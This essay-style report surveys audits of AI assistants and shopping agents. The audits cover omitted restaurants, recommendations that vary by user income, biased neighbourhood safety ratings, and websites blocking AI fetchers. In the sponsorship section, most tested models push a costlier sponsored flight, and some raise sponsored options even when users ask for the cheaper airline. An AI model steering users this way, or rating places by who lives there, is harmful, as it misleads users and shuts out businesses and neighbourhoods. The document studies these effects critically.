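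It is usually easier to show that an effect was foreseeable than that it was intended. Half a century of argument over Robert Moses's intent has depended on what one engineer remembered, whereas a highway planner in 1960 needed only a census map to see who lived on the cheap land. A broadband company that ranks streets by expected revenue can likewise see which ones come last. Intent still matters for blame and separates disparate treatment from disparate impact, but it doesn't change whether a family is cut off.

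How long a barrier lasts depends more on its structure than on the motive behind it. Shapiro's remark about laws and bridges applies to repairs as well. The federal Reconnecting Communities programme paid to mend some of the damage highways had done, but around the time the barrier study appeared, one of its co-authors, Sándor Juhász, said in the Complexity Science Hub's *Urban highways are barriers to social ties* that the new US government had stopped the programme. The highways are still there. An AI intermediary is much easier to alter, because a company can correct a bad ranking or eligibility rule overnight. But the effects may outlast the error, because a guesthouse that closed for lack of bookings will not reopen when the ranking improves.

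## Places, sellers and news sources that AI assistants leave out

How much a bad ranking can hurt a guesthouse depends on how often assistants leave out real businesses. Researchers have measured this most closely for restaurants. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent five language models nearly a million requests for places to eat. Their main measure is the invisibility rate, the share of real places that an assistant never recommends during a test.

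### Ten restaurants near here

The audit covered 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Chen and colleagues made up 320 users for each neighbourhood, one for every combination of eight age bands, five household incomes, two sexes and four kinds of connection to the area, from resident to tourist. Each request described the user and asked for ten restaurants within five kilometres of the neighbourhood's centre. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3. All ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so differences between users' lists come mainly from how the requests described the users.

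On average, 31.1 per cent of the names in the answers matched no real venue nearby. Chen and colleagues treat these names as invented, but some may belong to real restaurants elsewhere. A name counted as a match only if a venue with nearly the same name was within about ten kilometres of the neighbourhood's centre, so a real steakhouse on the far side of Houston would count as invented. So would a restaurant that opened after 2024, when the researchers obtained their main database. Adding 2026 Yelp listings barely changed which neighbourhoods had the most unmatched names, so new openings do not explain why some areas did worse than others.

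A traveller will find out that a restaurant was invented when she looks up the address, but she has no way to notice a real one that the assistant left out. Omissions were also much more common than inventions. Across all 320 users, the models on average never mentioned 94.2 per cent of the food venues within five kilometres.

The 94.2 per cent mostly reflects how few places fit into a chat reply, and is weak evidence that the models choose badly. The 320 answers for a neighbourhood contain at most 3,200 names, and a five-kilometre circle in Manhattan could easily hold more places to eat than that. Neighbourhoods with more venues had higher invisibility rates. The reference list also included cafés, which are an odd answer to a request for a restaurant.

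Newer models from the same companies did better, but not by much:

| Model | Names with no match nearby | Invisibility rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% | 90.4% |

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Luna live web search, which ought to help with places missing from its training data. Unmatched names fell significantly in only two of the five cities, and the invisibility rate rose significantly in three. Perhaps a search for restaurants in an area mostly returns articles about the same well-known places, but the researchers did not test this.

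### Choosing ten from a hundred

A model might leave out a restaurant because it has no information about it, or because it tends to choose others. To separate these two causes, Chen and colleagues drew 100 real venues at random for each neighbourhood, put their names and addresses into the request, and told the model to choose exactly ten. The models then invented practically no venues. But, on average, each model still never chose 41.5 per cent of the listed venues for any of the 320 users.

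The models must have left out the same venues whoever was asking, because the limit of ten venues per answer cannot explain why some never appeared. A model that picked at random would leave out any given venue with probability 0.9 each time. The probability of leaving it out all 320 times would be 0.9³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so practically every venue on every list would appear at least once.

At the other extreme, a model that gave everybody the same ten names would have an invisibility rate of 90 per cent. A knowledgeable local's rate would be somewhere in between, because some of the hundred places would be coffee shops or not very good. The 41.5 per cent therefore shows that the models have steady preferences, but not that the preferences are poor. List order may also affect the rate. Shopping agents respond strongly to an item's position in a list, and Chen and colleagues describe drawing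 one fixed sample for each neighbourhood but do not mention shuffling it between users.

The number of Yelp reviews a restaurant had mattered far more than its rating. One standard deviation more reviews raised the odds that a model ever recommended a listed restaurant by 39 per cent, while the same increase in rating raised them by only 2 per cent. Busier and more expensive restaurants also did somewhat better, with increases of 12 and 13 per cent. All the measured traits together explain little of the variation, though, so it is mostly unclear why a model skips a particular restaurant.

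Asking a second assistant would often not turn up the venues that the first left out. All five models left out 18.8 per cent of the listed venues, compared with the 2.0 per cent expected if each model's omissions were independent. The ratio of these figures, about nine, is the same measure of correlated exclusion that *Picking on the Same Person* applied to people. As with the speech recordings, some of the overlap may come from hard cases, here restaurants that are a poor choice for almost everybody.

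### Poor neighbourhoods and thin records

Chen and colleagues found no significant link between a neighbourhood's median income and its invisibility rate, either in the open-ended test or with the fixed lists. If assistants repeated the pattern of redlining, the rate should be higher in poorer neighbourhoods. With the fixed lists, it was slightly higher in dense, walkable neighbourhoods with many graduates. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that unmatched names were more common in richer areas. They suggest that these areas have more small restaurants that locals know well but few people write about online.

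The amount of information about a place did matter. In the open-ended test, neighbourhoods whose restaurants had fewer visits and Yelp reviews had more unmatched names and higher invisibility rates. This is close to what Tucker calls algorithmic exclusion.

However, the income result is weaker evidence against redlining than it first appears. The statistical model had no variable for race, and it adjusted for visits and reviews. If a poor neighbourhood has few reviews partly because outsiders avoid it, this adjustment hides some of the disadvantage of being poor, just as adjusting for expected demand makes a broadband company look fairer. On the unadjusted maps, unmatched names in Boston and Chicago broadly followed existing lines of inequality, including the divide between Chicago's North Side and its South and West Sides. The requests also did not mention safety, so the audit did not test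 whether a model would rank restaurants even lower in areas it associates with danger.

### Different answers for different diners

The fixed lists also allow a fair comparison between users, because everyone asking about a neighbourhood got suggestions from the same hundred venues. The typical bill at restaurants suggested to users with household incomes above $200,000 was more than double that at restaurants suggested to users with incomes below $25,000. The places suggested to the richer group also had 36.8 per cent fewer visits. Tourists got pricier, more distant and less popular restaurants than residents with the same income. Places suggested to users under 18 averaged about 1,095 recorded visits, against 621 for adults. Differences between men and women were smaller, but women got slightly cheaper places.

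It is reasonable to suggest cheaper restaurants to people with less money, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with fixed budgets, using only GPT-4o-mini. Everyone asking about the same city had the same budget, from $35 a head in Houston to $45 in the most expensive cities, which was enough for most of the listed venues. If the model had been adjusting only for what people could afford, the differences between users should have disappeared, but 8 of the 13 that had been significant without a budget remained. Restaurants suggested to the richest users still cost $13.30 more than those suggested to the poorest, and restaurants suggested to people over 80 cost $12.10 more than those suggested to under-18s.

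The age comparison is not very troubling, since few people would recommend the same restaurant to a child and an 80-year-old. The income result is harder to excuse, because income mainly helps an assistant guess what someone is willing to spend, and these users had already given their budgets. Richer people may still have different tastes on average, but a poorer user who gives a budget of $45 is asking for a restaurant at that price, rather than one that people with her income tend to like. She may never hear about a restaurant she would like and can afford, and the restaurant may lose a customer.

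### Who would gain the customers

Chen and colleagues also simulated what would happen if 10 per cent of restaurant visits in each neighbourhood followed the models' recommendations. The change in a restaurant's visits is

0.1 × (its share of recommendations − its share of real visits) × all visits in the neighbourhood.

In a neighbourhood with 100,000 visits a year, a restaurant with 1 per cent of the visits and 3 per cent of the recommendations would gain 200 visits a year. Multiplying that by the typical bill gives the change in revenue.

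The businesses that gained were mostly small. The average independent restaurant gained about $14,300 a year, while the average McDonald's lost about $42,400 and the average Chick-fil-A about $35,800. This should reassure anyone worried that AI will funnel customers to big chains, at least for restaurants.

But the average includes many restaurants that lose visits. Under the formula, a restaurant that is never recommended loses 10 per cent of its visits, even if it is independent. Real visits are also so concentrated on chains that even random recommendations would move customers from McDonald's to smaller places, so the result is only partly due to the models' choice of restaurants. The simulation also counts all 320 users equally, though a quarter are tourists and a fifth have household incomes above $200,000. Both groups got pricier and less popular restaurants, and both make up a smaller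 share of real diners, so the actual shift would probably be smaller.

The simulation also covers only a single round. Chen and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which a restaurant that models leave out gets fewer customers, so it gets fewer reviews and is even less likely to be recommended by the next model. This is plausible given how much review counts matter, but confirming it would take repeated audits over several years.

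### Universities and countries

Similar evidence exists for whole countries, though it comes from older and weaker models. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) made up 360 master's applicants from 40 countries, varying their gender and economic class. They asked three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, to suggest three universities for each applicant. Depending on the model, between 52 and 80 per cent of the suggestions were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Those two countries have about 19 per cent of the universities in the QS World University Rankings, which the researchers used as their list of real options. Llama named one of the roughly 46 Indian universities on that list, and the other two models named none.

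Where international students actually enrol would be a fairer yardstick than the share of listed universities, because many students who ask for advice about a master's degree do want to go to America or Britain. But students who wanted to stay closer to home did not reliably get help by saying so. When Shailya and colleagues added a request for universities accessible from the student's location, India and Brazil still scored zero on their measure of how well each model represented a country, and Llama's scores for Japan, Germany and Italy fell from above 0.8 to zero.

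The models also recommended different universities to students of different classes. The researchers scored each university from 0 to 1 by its QS rank, and Mistral's suggestions averaged 0.96 for students who called themselves high-class and 0.57 for those who called themselves low-class. Those scores correspond to average ranks of about 44 and 513. The students had asked where they had a good chance of acceptance, and wealth is a poor guide to that. Cost matters too, but Shailya and colleagues point out that many leading universities offer scholarships, which a poorer student may never hear about if the models leave those universities out.

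Other tests of bias between countries are less directly relevant to exclusion. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked ten models 100 questions each in 2024, such as whether to interview the candidate from India or the one from the UK. GPT-3.5 picked a side in 95 of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25. But the score counts how often a model picked a side, regardless of which side it picked, so a model that always chose at random would get the worst possible score without disadvantaging any country.

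### How shopping agents choose products

Online sellers depend on similar choices, which researchers can study by changing one detail at a time. In one set of experiments, researchers built a mock online shop and had agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it. The researchers randomized where products appeared on the page and varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some of the others.

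A product's position had a large effect on how often the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise it by only about 17 per cent. Position still mattered when the agents read a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

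Small differences in reputation also mattered. The researchers used a standard choice model, in which each feature adds to a product's score and a change of *x* in the score multiplies the odds of a purchase by *eˣ*. For Claude Sonnet 4, an extra 0.1 on a product's star rating added 0.49 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 1.63. A product that the agent had chosen 10 per cent of the time would then be chosen 15.4 per cent of the time, or 20.3 per cent with GPT-4.1. Doubling the number of reviews let a seller charge between 17 and 37 per cent more without losing sales, depending on the model. As with the restaurants, a new business with few reviews starts at a large disadvantage, even if its customers are happy.

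Human shoppers also favour the top of the page and trust reviews, but an AI agent's preferences can change more suddenly. Updating the model behind an agent could reshuffle market shares even if the products on sale stayed the same. A seller could lose much of its trade overnight and might then recover it with the next update.

Sellers can respond by writing for the agents. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the description of one product in each category, without inventing features, and measured its sales again. Sales did not change significantly in three-quarters of the cases. In the rest the gains were large, and one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points. If the technique becomes reliable, small sellers who cannot afford to keep rewriting their listings may fall behind. Rewriting would not help a shop whose website blocks agents.

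### Paying to be recommended

Sellers may also be able to pay to appear in an assistant's answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and Google already runs them in its AI search summaries. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much sponsorship could change an assistant's recommendations. They set up 23 models as booking assistants for a travel company and suggested, but did not require, that the models favour certain sponsoring airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored option and a similar unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

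Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended it 64.1 per cent of the time to users whose requests suggested they were well off, and 48.6 per cent of the time to poorer ones. Even when users asked for the cheaper airline by name, Grok 4.1 brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in roughly nine cases out of ten.

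The flight test result seems to conflict with the mock shop, where a "sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to buy a product. If agents would have chosen a product 10 per cent of the time without the tag, they chose it between 7.9 and 8.9 per cent of the time with it. The results probably differ because the shop's agents worked for the buyer and saw the tag on somebody else's page, while in the flight test the company running the assistant asked it to favour the sponsors. An airline that wants to influence AI intermediaries would therefore do better to pay the company that runs the assistant than to buy a label on a website.

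Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten newer open models and two older OpenAI ones. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time. Both teams used an AI model to judge what each reply recommended, and the figure depends heavily on which model does the grading. When Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate was 47, 65 or 71 per cent. The exact percentages in both studies are therefore less reliable than the finding that sponsorship often works.

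Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence, which was to add a sentence to the user's message asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations from the open models fell to 1.0 per cent, and the two OpenAI models made none. The paper's title credits the table, but the sentence also tells the assistant how to choose. A version without the table, which told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and not discuss sponsorship, still cut the rate to 2.4 per cent. Most of the reduction seems to come from stating a clear rule.

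This works well for flights, where most people want the cheapest ticket at a decent time. Such a rule would be harder to write for a guesthouse or a restaurant, and users have to suspect a problem before they try to prevent it. A comparison table also doesn't help a business that the assistant never considered, because the business won't appear in it. Both studies show how models behave when a company asks them to favour sponsors, but not how many companies do this.

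### Whose news gets through

News outlets depend on AI intermediaries much as restaurants do. About 10 per cent of people across 48 countries now use chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, according to a survey cited in *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the sources that chatbots and search engines use. The researchers turned each of 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries into a question. They put the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar with web search switched on. They varied the user's language and location, so that a "local" asked in the national language from the country where the event happened, and a "foreigner" asked in English from the United States.

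Only 41.3 per cent of the outlets that search engines gave local users were domestic. The share was even lower for the language models, by between 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.6 points for Perplexity. GPT-4o-mini's shortfall was not significant when compared with Google alone, and GPT-4o-mini returned more domestic news than Google in Peru and El Salvador. For the other kinds of user, the result depended on the model.

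The researchers also measured how many different outlets each system relied on. They took two answers from the same system, picked one outlet at random from each, and calculated the probability *C* that the two outlets were the same. Each system's score was 1/*C*, the effective number of outlets. A system that drew evenly on 100 outlets would have *C* = 0.01 and a score of 100. A system that mostly used a few outlets would score much lower, even if it also used many others once or twice. For questions in English about events in a single country, every model scored lower than the search engines. For questions in the local language the results were mixed, and Grok drew on a wider range of outlets than the search engines did.

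Models can respond strongly to a user's location, so missing location information does not seem to be the main problem. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) added the user's country to requests that had nothing to do with geography, such as one for a metaphor about time. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned that country in 0.04 per cent of its answers without the addition and in up to 31.7 per cent with it. So an assistant may mention Peru when a Peruvian asks for a metaphor, and still rely on foreign outlets when the same person asks about Peruvian politics.

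Kerche and colleagues found that domestic outlets generally did better in countries with more registered national web addresses. Only Brazil and Argentina had an average domestic share above 50 per cent. A country with a small online press, like a restaurant with few reviews, has less online material for AI assistants to draw on. Some outlets may also be missing because they block AI systems from reading their pages, but the study did not examine this.

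These results have limitations. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and for GPT-4o-mini the researchers could see only the sources it cited, while for the others they counted every source the system retrieved. More domestic news is also not always better. Where a government puts pressure on the press, a foreign outlet may be the only one free to report a scandal, and Kerche and colleagues recommend a balance of domestic and foreign news. But it is usually local reporters who cover council meetings and hospital closures, and they need readers to pay for that work. People who read an AI summary seldom click through to its sources, so an outlet could lose income even when the assistant uses its work.

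## How language models rate neighbourhoods for safety

The diners Chen and colleagues invented never mentioned danger, but real travellers often ask about it. If an assistant treats a neighbourhood as unsafe, it could leave out every business there. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) compared language models' safety ratings with recorded crime and with who lives in each place to examine what the ratings are based on.

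### The name and the coordinates

The experiment tested seven models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, on 77 neighbourhoods in Chicago and 109 in Los Angeles. Each prompt asked the model to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in a place, using a whole number from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). The prompt gave the neighbourhood's name, its latitude and longitude, or both. Coordinates identify the same place without its reputation, so comparing the ratings shows how the name affects them.

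Nguyen and Lin averaged the numbers from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, instead of using the single number the model printed. If a model gave 4 and 5 a probability of 50% each, the score would be 4.5. This lets the researchers detect differences that whole numbers would hide.

Six of the seven models gave nearly the same safety rating to every neighbourhood in Chicago when given only its coordinates. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.01 to 0.13 points with coordinates and 0.20 to 1.67 points with names. For the seventh, GPT-4o, it was 0.67 points with coordinates and 1.49 with names.

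The neighbourhood's name affected the ratings more than the city in the prompt. When Nguyen and Lin asked GPT-4o-mini about neighbourhoods placed in the wrong city, such as "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", which is in Chicago, its ratings barely changed. The model may have recognised the Chicago neighbourhood and ignored the mistake, but it would still have been relying on the name.

In Chicago, all seven models tended to give lower safety ratings to neighbourhoods with more violent crime per resident, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.80. The same was true in Los Angeles for every model except Qwen2.5-7B, whose ratings had no clear relationship with crime there.

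### Crime, or who lives there

Adding the name also lowered ratings more in Chicago neighbourhoods with a larger share of black residents. Across the city, that share has a correlation of 0.75 with the violent crime rate, so a model that responded only to crime would produce similar ratings to one that responded only to race. Once Nguyen and Lin adjusted for crime and income, the effect of race was unclear in six of the seven models. Chicago is so segregated that it has few high-crime neighbourhoods with few black residents, so the data cannot show whether the bias exists in the city.

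Los Angeles offers a better test because its neighbourhoods range from 4 to 92 per cent Hispanic and this share is much less tied to crime. Nguyen and Lin fitted the equation

rating = *a* + *b*₁ × crime + *b*₂ × Hispanic share + *b*₃ × log income,

with crime, share and log income each measured in standard deviations from the city's average. The coefficient *b*₂ is the change in rating that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in the Hispanic share when crime and income stay the same. It was negative for all seven models.

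If two Los Angeles neighbourhoods have equal crime and income, but one is 11 per cent Hispanic and the other 78 per cent, the difference of 67 percentage points is about 2.6 standard deviations. For GPT-4o-mini *b*₂ is −0.44, so the second neighbourhood's rating is 2.6 × 0.44, or 1.14 points, lower. According to Nguyen and Lin, the difference in crime alone between the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods changes the model's ratings by about the same amount.

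They checked this by matching real neighbourhoods. They paired each one that was at least half Hispanic with one that was at most a quarter Hispanic and had a similar violent crime rate, and discarded pairs that differed too much. If a model rated the first neighbourhood 5.0 and the second 6.2, the gap for that pair would be −1.2. The 28 pairs gave these averages:

| Model | Correlation of rating with violent crime | Effect of Hispanic share (*b*₂) | Average gap within pairs |
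|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.38 | −0.62 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −0.44 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.73 | −0.49 | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | −0.70 | −0.52 | −2.30 |

The pairs match on crime but not on income, which probably makes some gaps too large. DeepSeek V4's average gap is 2.30 points, but its regression coefficient *b*₂ implies a gap of only 1.35 points between the two imaginary neighbourhoods. The regression therefore gives the better estimate of the gap's size.

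Nguyen and Lin attribute the remaining penalty purely to who lives in a neighbourhood. This is a little strong, because their equation leaves out street lighting, nightlife and anything else that might differ between Hispanic and white areas and affect how safe a walk is. They did rule out fame as an explanation, since adjusting for how often people look up a neighbourhood on Wikipedia and how often its name appears in a large collection of training text made almost no difference.

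### Could policing explain it?

Crime records partly reflect where police patrol, so a study that adjusts for recorded crime may be adjusting for the wrong thing. To address this, Nguyen and Lin separated offences that almost always reach the records, above all homicide, from those that officers mostly find themselves, such as trespassing and drug possession. If the models had absorbed patterns of policing, they should give lower safety ratings to neighbourhoods with more officer-discovered offences than to others with the same homicide rate.

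In Los Angeles, all seven models gave lower safety ratings where homicide was higher, at a given level of officer-discovered offences. At a given homicide rate, ratings were slightly higher where officers had found more offences. The test is limited in Los Angeles because the data leaves out drug and vice offences, and in Chicago because homicide and officer-discovered offences have a correlation of 0.89, which makes them hard to separate.

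The test also doesn't account for crime that victims never report. If people in Hispanic neighbourhoods are less willing to call the police about a robbery, the true risk there is higher than the records show, and part of the penalty could be justified. Heavy policing would have the opposite effect, inflating recorded crime and making the models look less biased than they are. Violent crime per resident is also a rough measure of the danger to someone walking at night, because Nguyen and Lin's figures include violence between partners, and a district with many visitors and few residents will look more dangerous than it is.

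### Why hiding the name does not help

The prompts never mentioned race or ethnicity, so a company could not fix the problem by removing those details. It could remove the neighbourhood's name, but most of the models would then rate every place nearly the same, and travellers would lose accurate warnings as well as unfair ones.

Adding each neighbourhood's true crime ranking within its city to the prompt did not work well either. When Nguyen and Lin tried this with GPT-4o-mini, the link between the effect of a neighbourhood's name and its black share of residents weakened in Chicago, from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the link with the Hispanic share strengthened, from −0.59 to −0.68.

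Hiding a neighbourhood's name may also conceal less about the place as models improve. Given only coordinates, GPT-4o already rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood in each Los Angeles pair 0.34 points lower on average. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, could rank places around the world by population density quite well from coordinates alone, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. None of the five other models tested scored above 0.40 without a place name.

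Wongso and colleagues also had the six models rate the average intelligence, morality, work ethic, likability and attractiveness of residents at 2,000 locations. All six gave lower ratings where infant mortality, the study's measure of poverty, was higher. This pattern was least visible in GPT-6 Luna, which rated almost every place about 5 out of 10 on three of the five traits, but the small remaining differences in its intelligence ratings still followed infant mortality. Training a model to avoid offensive answers may therefore not remove the associations that affect its other choices.

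### From a rating to a recommendation

The effect of a 1.14-point penalty depends on how software uses the rating, which Nguyen and Lin did not test. If an agent rejected hotels in areas rated below 5, a fall from 5.6 to 4.5 would exclude every hotel in the area. If it used safety only to break ties, the same fall might change nothing, and an agent that ignored safety would be unaffected.

The closest evidence comes from house-hunting. For *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, a study for the National Fair Housing Alliance, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven older models to suggest postcodes for home buyers in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The buyers were black, Hispanic, white or of no stated race, and some requests mentioned qualities such as safety and walkability. For family homes in Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent black buyers to mostly black postcodes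 on the South Side and everyone else mainly to the North Side. An estate agent who did this would break the Fair Housing Act, which forbids steering buyers by race.

The results varied a lot between cities. In Houston, adding preferences removed or reversed the steering of black buyers towards black areas. Requests about budget and distance produced little steering outside Houston, perhaps because they leave less to interpret than a word like "safe". Samad and colleagues did not test "safe" separately, so their audit cannot show how much of the steering came from ideas about danger.

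Products that could act on such ideas already exist. Google's Ask Maps, which uses Gemini models to answer questions inside Google Maps, can find hotels and fill a food order, according to *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more* (Daniel, 2026). In November it gained itineraries and appointment booking and began expanding to more than 30 European countries, according to *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026). Daniel's announcement does not explain whether a neighbourhood's reputation affects which hotels appear, and a traveller who asks for a hotel within walking distance of restaurants would have no way to tell.

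### Maps that avoid dangerous streets

Software companies considered rating neighbourhoods for safety long before language models. In 2012 Microsoft patented a way to plan walking routes using crime statistics and, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, demographic information. Windows Central's *MS patents GPS technology to help keep pedestrians safe* quotes the patent's example of routes through "neighborhoods with violent crime statistics below a certain threshold". Critics called it the "avoid ghetto" feature. The author Sarah Chinn, quoted in Chang's *The "Avoid Ghetto" Walking App* (2012), understood why people might want it but thought it would reinforce false assumptions that link crime with being poor and not white. Antipode Online's *Can we get there from here?* compared it to redlining.

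Routing people without regard to safety can also harm them. In 2023 several drivers came to harm in Cape Town on routes through or near the township of Nyanga. A woman died in March after a rock came through her car window, and in November robbers shot an American tourist in the face soon after he left the airport. Marks (2023), in *Google Maps will no longer direct visitors through Cape Town township*, writes that navigation apps had reportedly sent both of them that way. Google then agreed with South Africa's tourism ministry to stop recommending the route.

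Google's change at first applied to only one intersection, on the edge of Nyanga, according to TopAuto's *Google Maps will now avoid certain areas in South Africa*. In DW's *South Africa turns to Google in bid to curb crime* (2023), Google's director for South Africa said that police had identified about 58 such hotspots, but that the company could remove one only when the authorities asked. A language model's low rating doesn't depend on a request from the authorities, and it may cover a whole neighbourhood.

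### Who pays for a false alarm

A traveller has good reason to prefer a cautious assistant. If it warns her about a safe street, she loses a few minutes or a good dinner, but if it fails to warn her about a dangerous one, she could die. *DangerMaps* (Oppenlaender, 2025) follows this reasoning. Its prototype asks a language model to score 75-metre squares of a city from 0 to 100 for a particular traveller, then colours them from red to green. Oppenlaender wants to minimise false alarms, but considers only how they affect travellers, who might miss an experience or lose trust in the app.

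Marking a square red also harms the people who live and work there. If an assistant wrongly steers 1,000 diners a year away from a street, each diner loses little, but the street's restaurants together lose 1,000 customers. Most of those diners will eat elsewhere, so the city may lose almost nothing, but the money leaves one of the neighbourhoods least able to afford the loss. Neither the traveller nor the company running the assistant has much reason to consider this loss.

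Assistants should still warn people about danger. The Cape Town warnings were based on recent, documented attacks and concerned a through route, and a driver who wanted to visit Nyanga could still go there. Leaving a guesthouse out of a hotel search because of its neighbourhood is a bigger step, since the guesthouse loses a customer who never learns it was an option. A list that includes the guesthouse and mentions recent robberies on the walk from the station would serve a traveller better, because she could then take a taxi. Delivery companies face a harder choice because they also have to protect their drivers.

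### How a low rating could feed itself

The feedback loop that Chen and colleagues fear for individual restaurants could also lower a whole neighbourhood's safety rating. With fewer visitors, some shops may close, and a later model would then learn from a more negative record of the area. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham describe user behaviour as a recognised source of bias when it shapes the data that feeds back into AI systems. Google's maps, for example, draw on contributions from more than 500 million people.

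There is some evidence that models rate emptier streets as less safe. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, asked four models to label street photographs from 56 cities as safe or unsafe and give keywords to explain each answer. The signs of danger they gave included isolation and limited pedestrian activity, so models could start to label a street unsafe if it lost its visitors. But the models labelled only 5.5 to 24.9 per cent of the scenes unsafe, compared with 51 per cent in the human ratings.

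A loop like this can level off. Suppose a bad rating drives away 10 per cent of a neighbourhood's visitors, and each loss causes a further loss *f* times as large in the next round. If *f* is less than 1, the losses add up to 10/(1 − *f*) per cent, which is about 14 per cent when *f* is 0.3 and 50 per cent when *f* is 0.8. None of these studies followed a neighbourhood for long enough to estimate *f*, which could be close to zero. With fewer people to rob, recorded crime might also fall and push the ratings back up, unless the emptier streets became more dangerous.

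## Websites that refuse AI agents, and agents that hide their users

A restaurant in an area that assistants rate as safe can still lose a booking if its website blocks the traveller's AI agent. Websites have long tried to block some bots, such as those that copy prices or buy up concert tickets. But an AI agent may be opening one page for one person, who usually sees only the agent's answer and may never learn that a site blocked the agent.

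### How a site recognises an agent

A program that opens a web page normally sends a short piece of text, called a user-agent string, that names it. The software that fetches pages for ChatGPT, for example, uses the name ChatGPT-User. Any program can copy another program's string, so sites also look at the visitor's network address, whether it runs the page's scripts as a normal browser would, and how it behaves over time. Addresses are harder to fake, and OpenAI, Anthropic and others publish the ones their fetchers use so that sites can check whether a visitor's string is genuine.

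Websites usually publish their policy on automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages those visitors should not visit. Visitors can ignore the file, so enforcement mostly falls to network companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver pages for many sites and block traffic they take for bots. A company can also forbid agents in its terms of sale. This does not stop an agent from reaching the page, but it gives the company grounds to cancel orders that agents place.

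### One site in five

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often popular sites refuse an agent because of its name. In October 2026 they fetched up to three pages from each of 4,705 sites under 15 different identities. They also fetched each page three times as an ordinary Chrome browser within a minute or two, and counted a refusal only if all three Chrome visits succeeded. The requests came from the same university network and, for the names below, differed only in the user-agent string.

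| Name the software gave | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot (Google's search crawler) | 21.6% |
| ClaudeBot (collects training data for Anthropic) | 27.8% |

The Googlebot row suggests that sites often refuse visitors that claim a well-known name without being able to prove it, rather than singling out AI. The researchers tested this by having Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses Anthropic's published addresses, request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. It received 77 per cent of them. The sites blocked only 2 per cent, and the fetcher itself declined to open another 14 per cent, for example because of robots.txt. If the same share held across all the sites, the 17.7 per cent in the table would fall to about 4 per cent for people using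 Claude. The one-in-five figure therefore describes agents that cannot prove their names.

Sites' refusals rarely match their robots.txt files. Of the refusals the three assistants' fetchers received, 88 per cent came from sites whose robots.txt did not forbid the fetcher, so a researcher who read only those files would miss most of these refusals. Of the sites that did forbid a fetcher, 62 per cent served it the page anyway.

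Two network companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, deliver pages for 49 per cent of the sites and account for 75 per cent of the refusals. Sites that use Akamai often refuse bots of any kind. Of these sites, 45 per cent refused ChatGPT-User and 32 per cent refused the unknown bot. Among sites that use Cloudflare, 27 per cent refused ChatGPT-User but only 0.9 per cent refused the unknown bot, which suggests a rule that targets AI bots by name.

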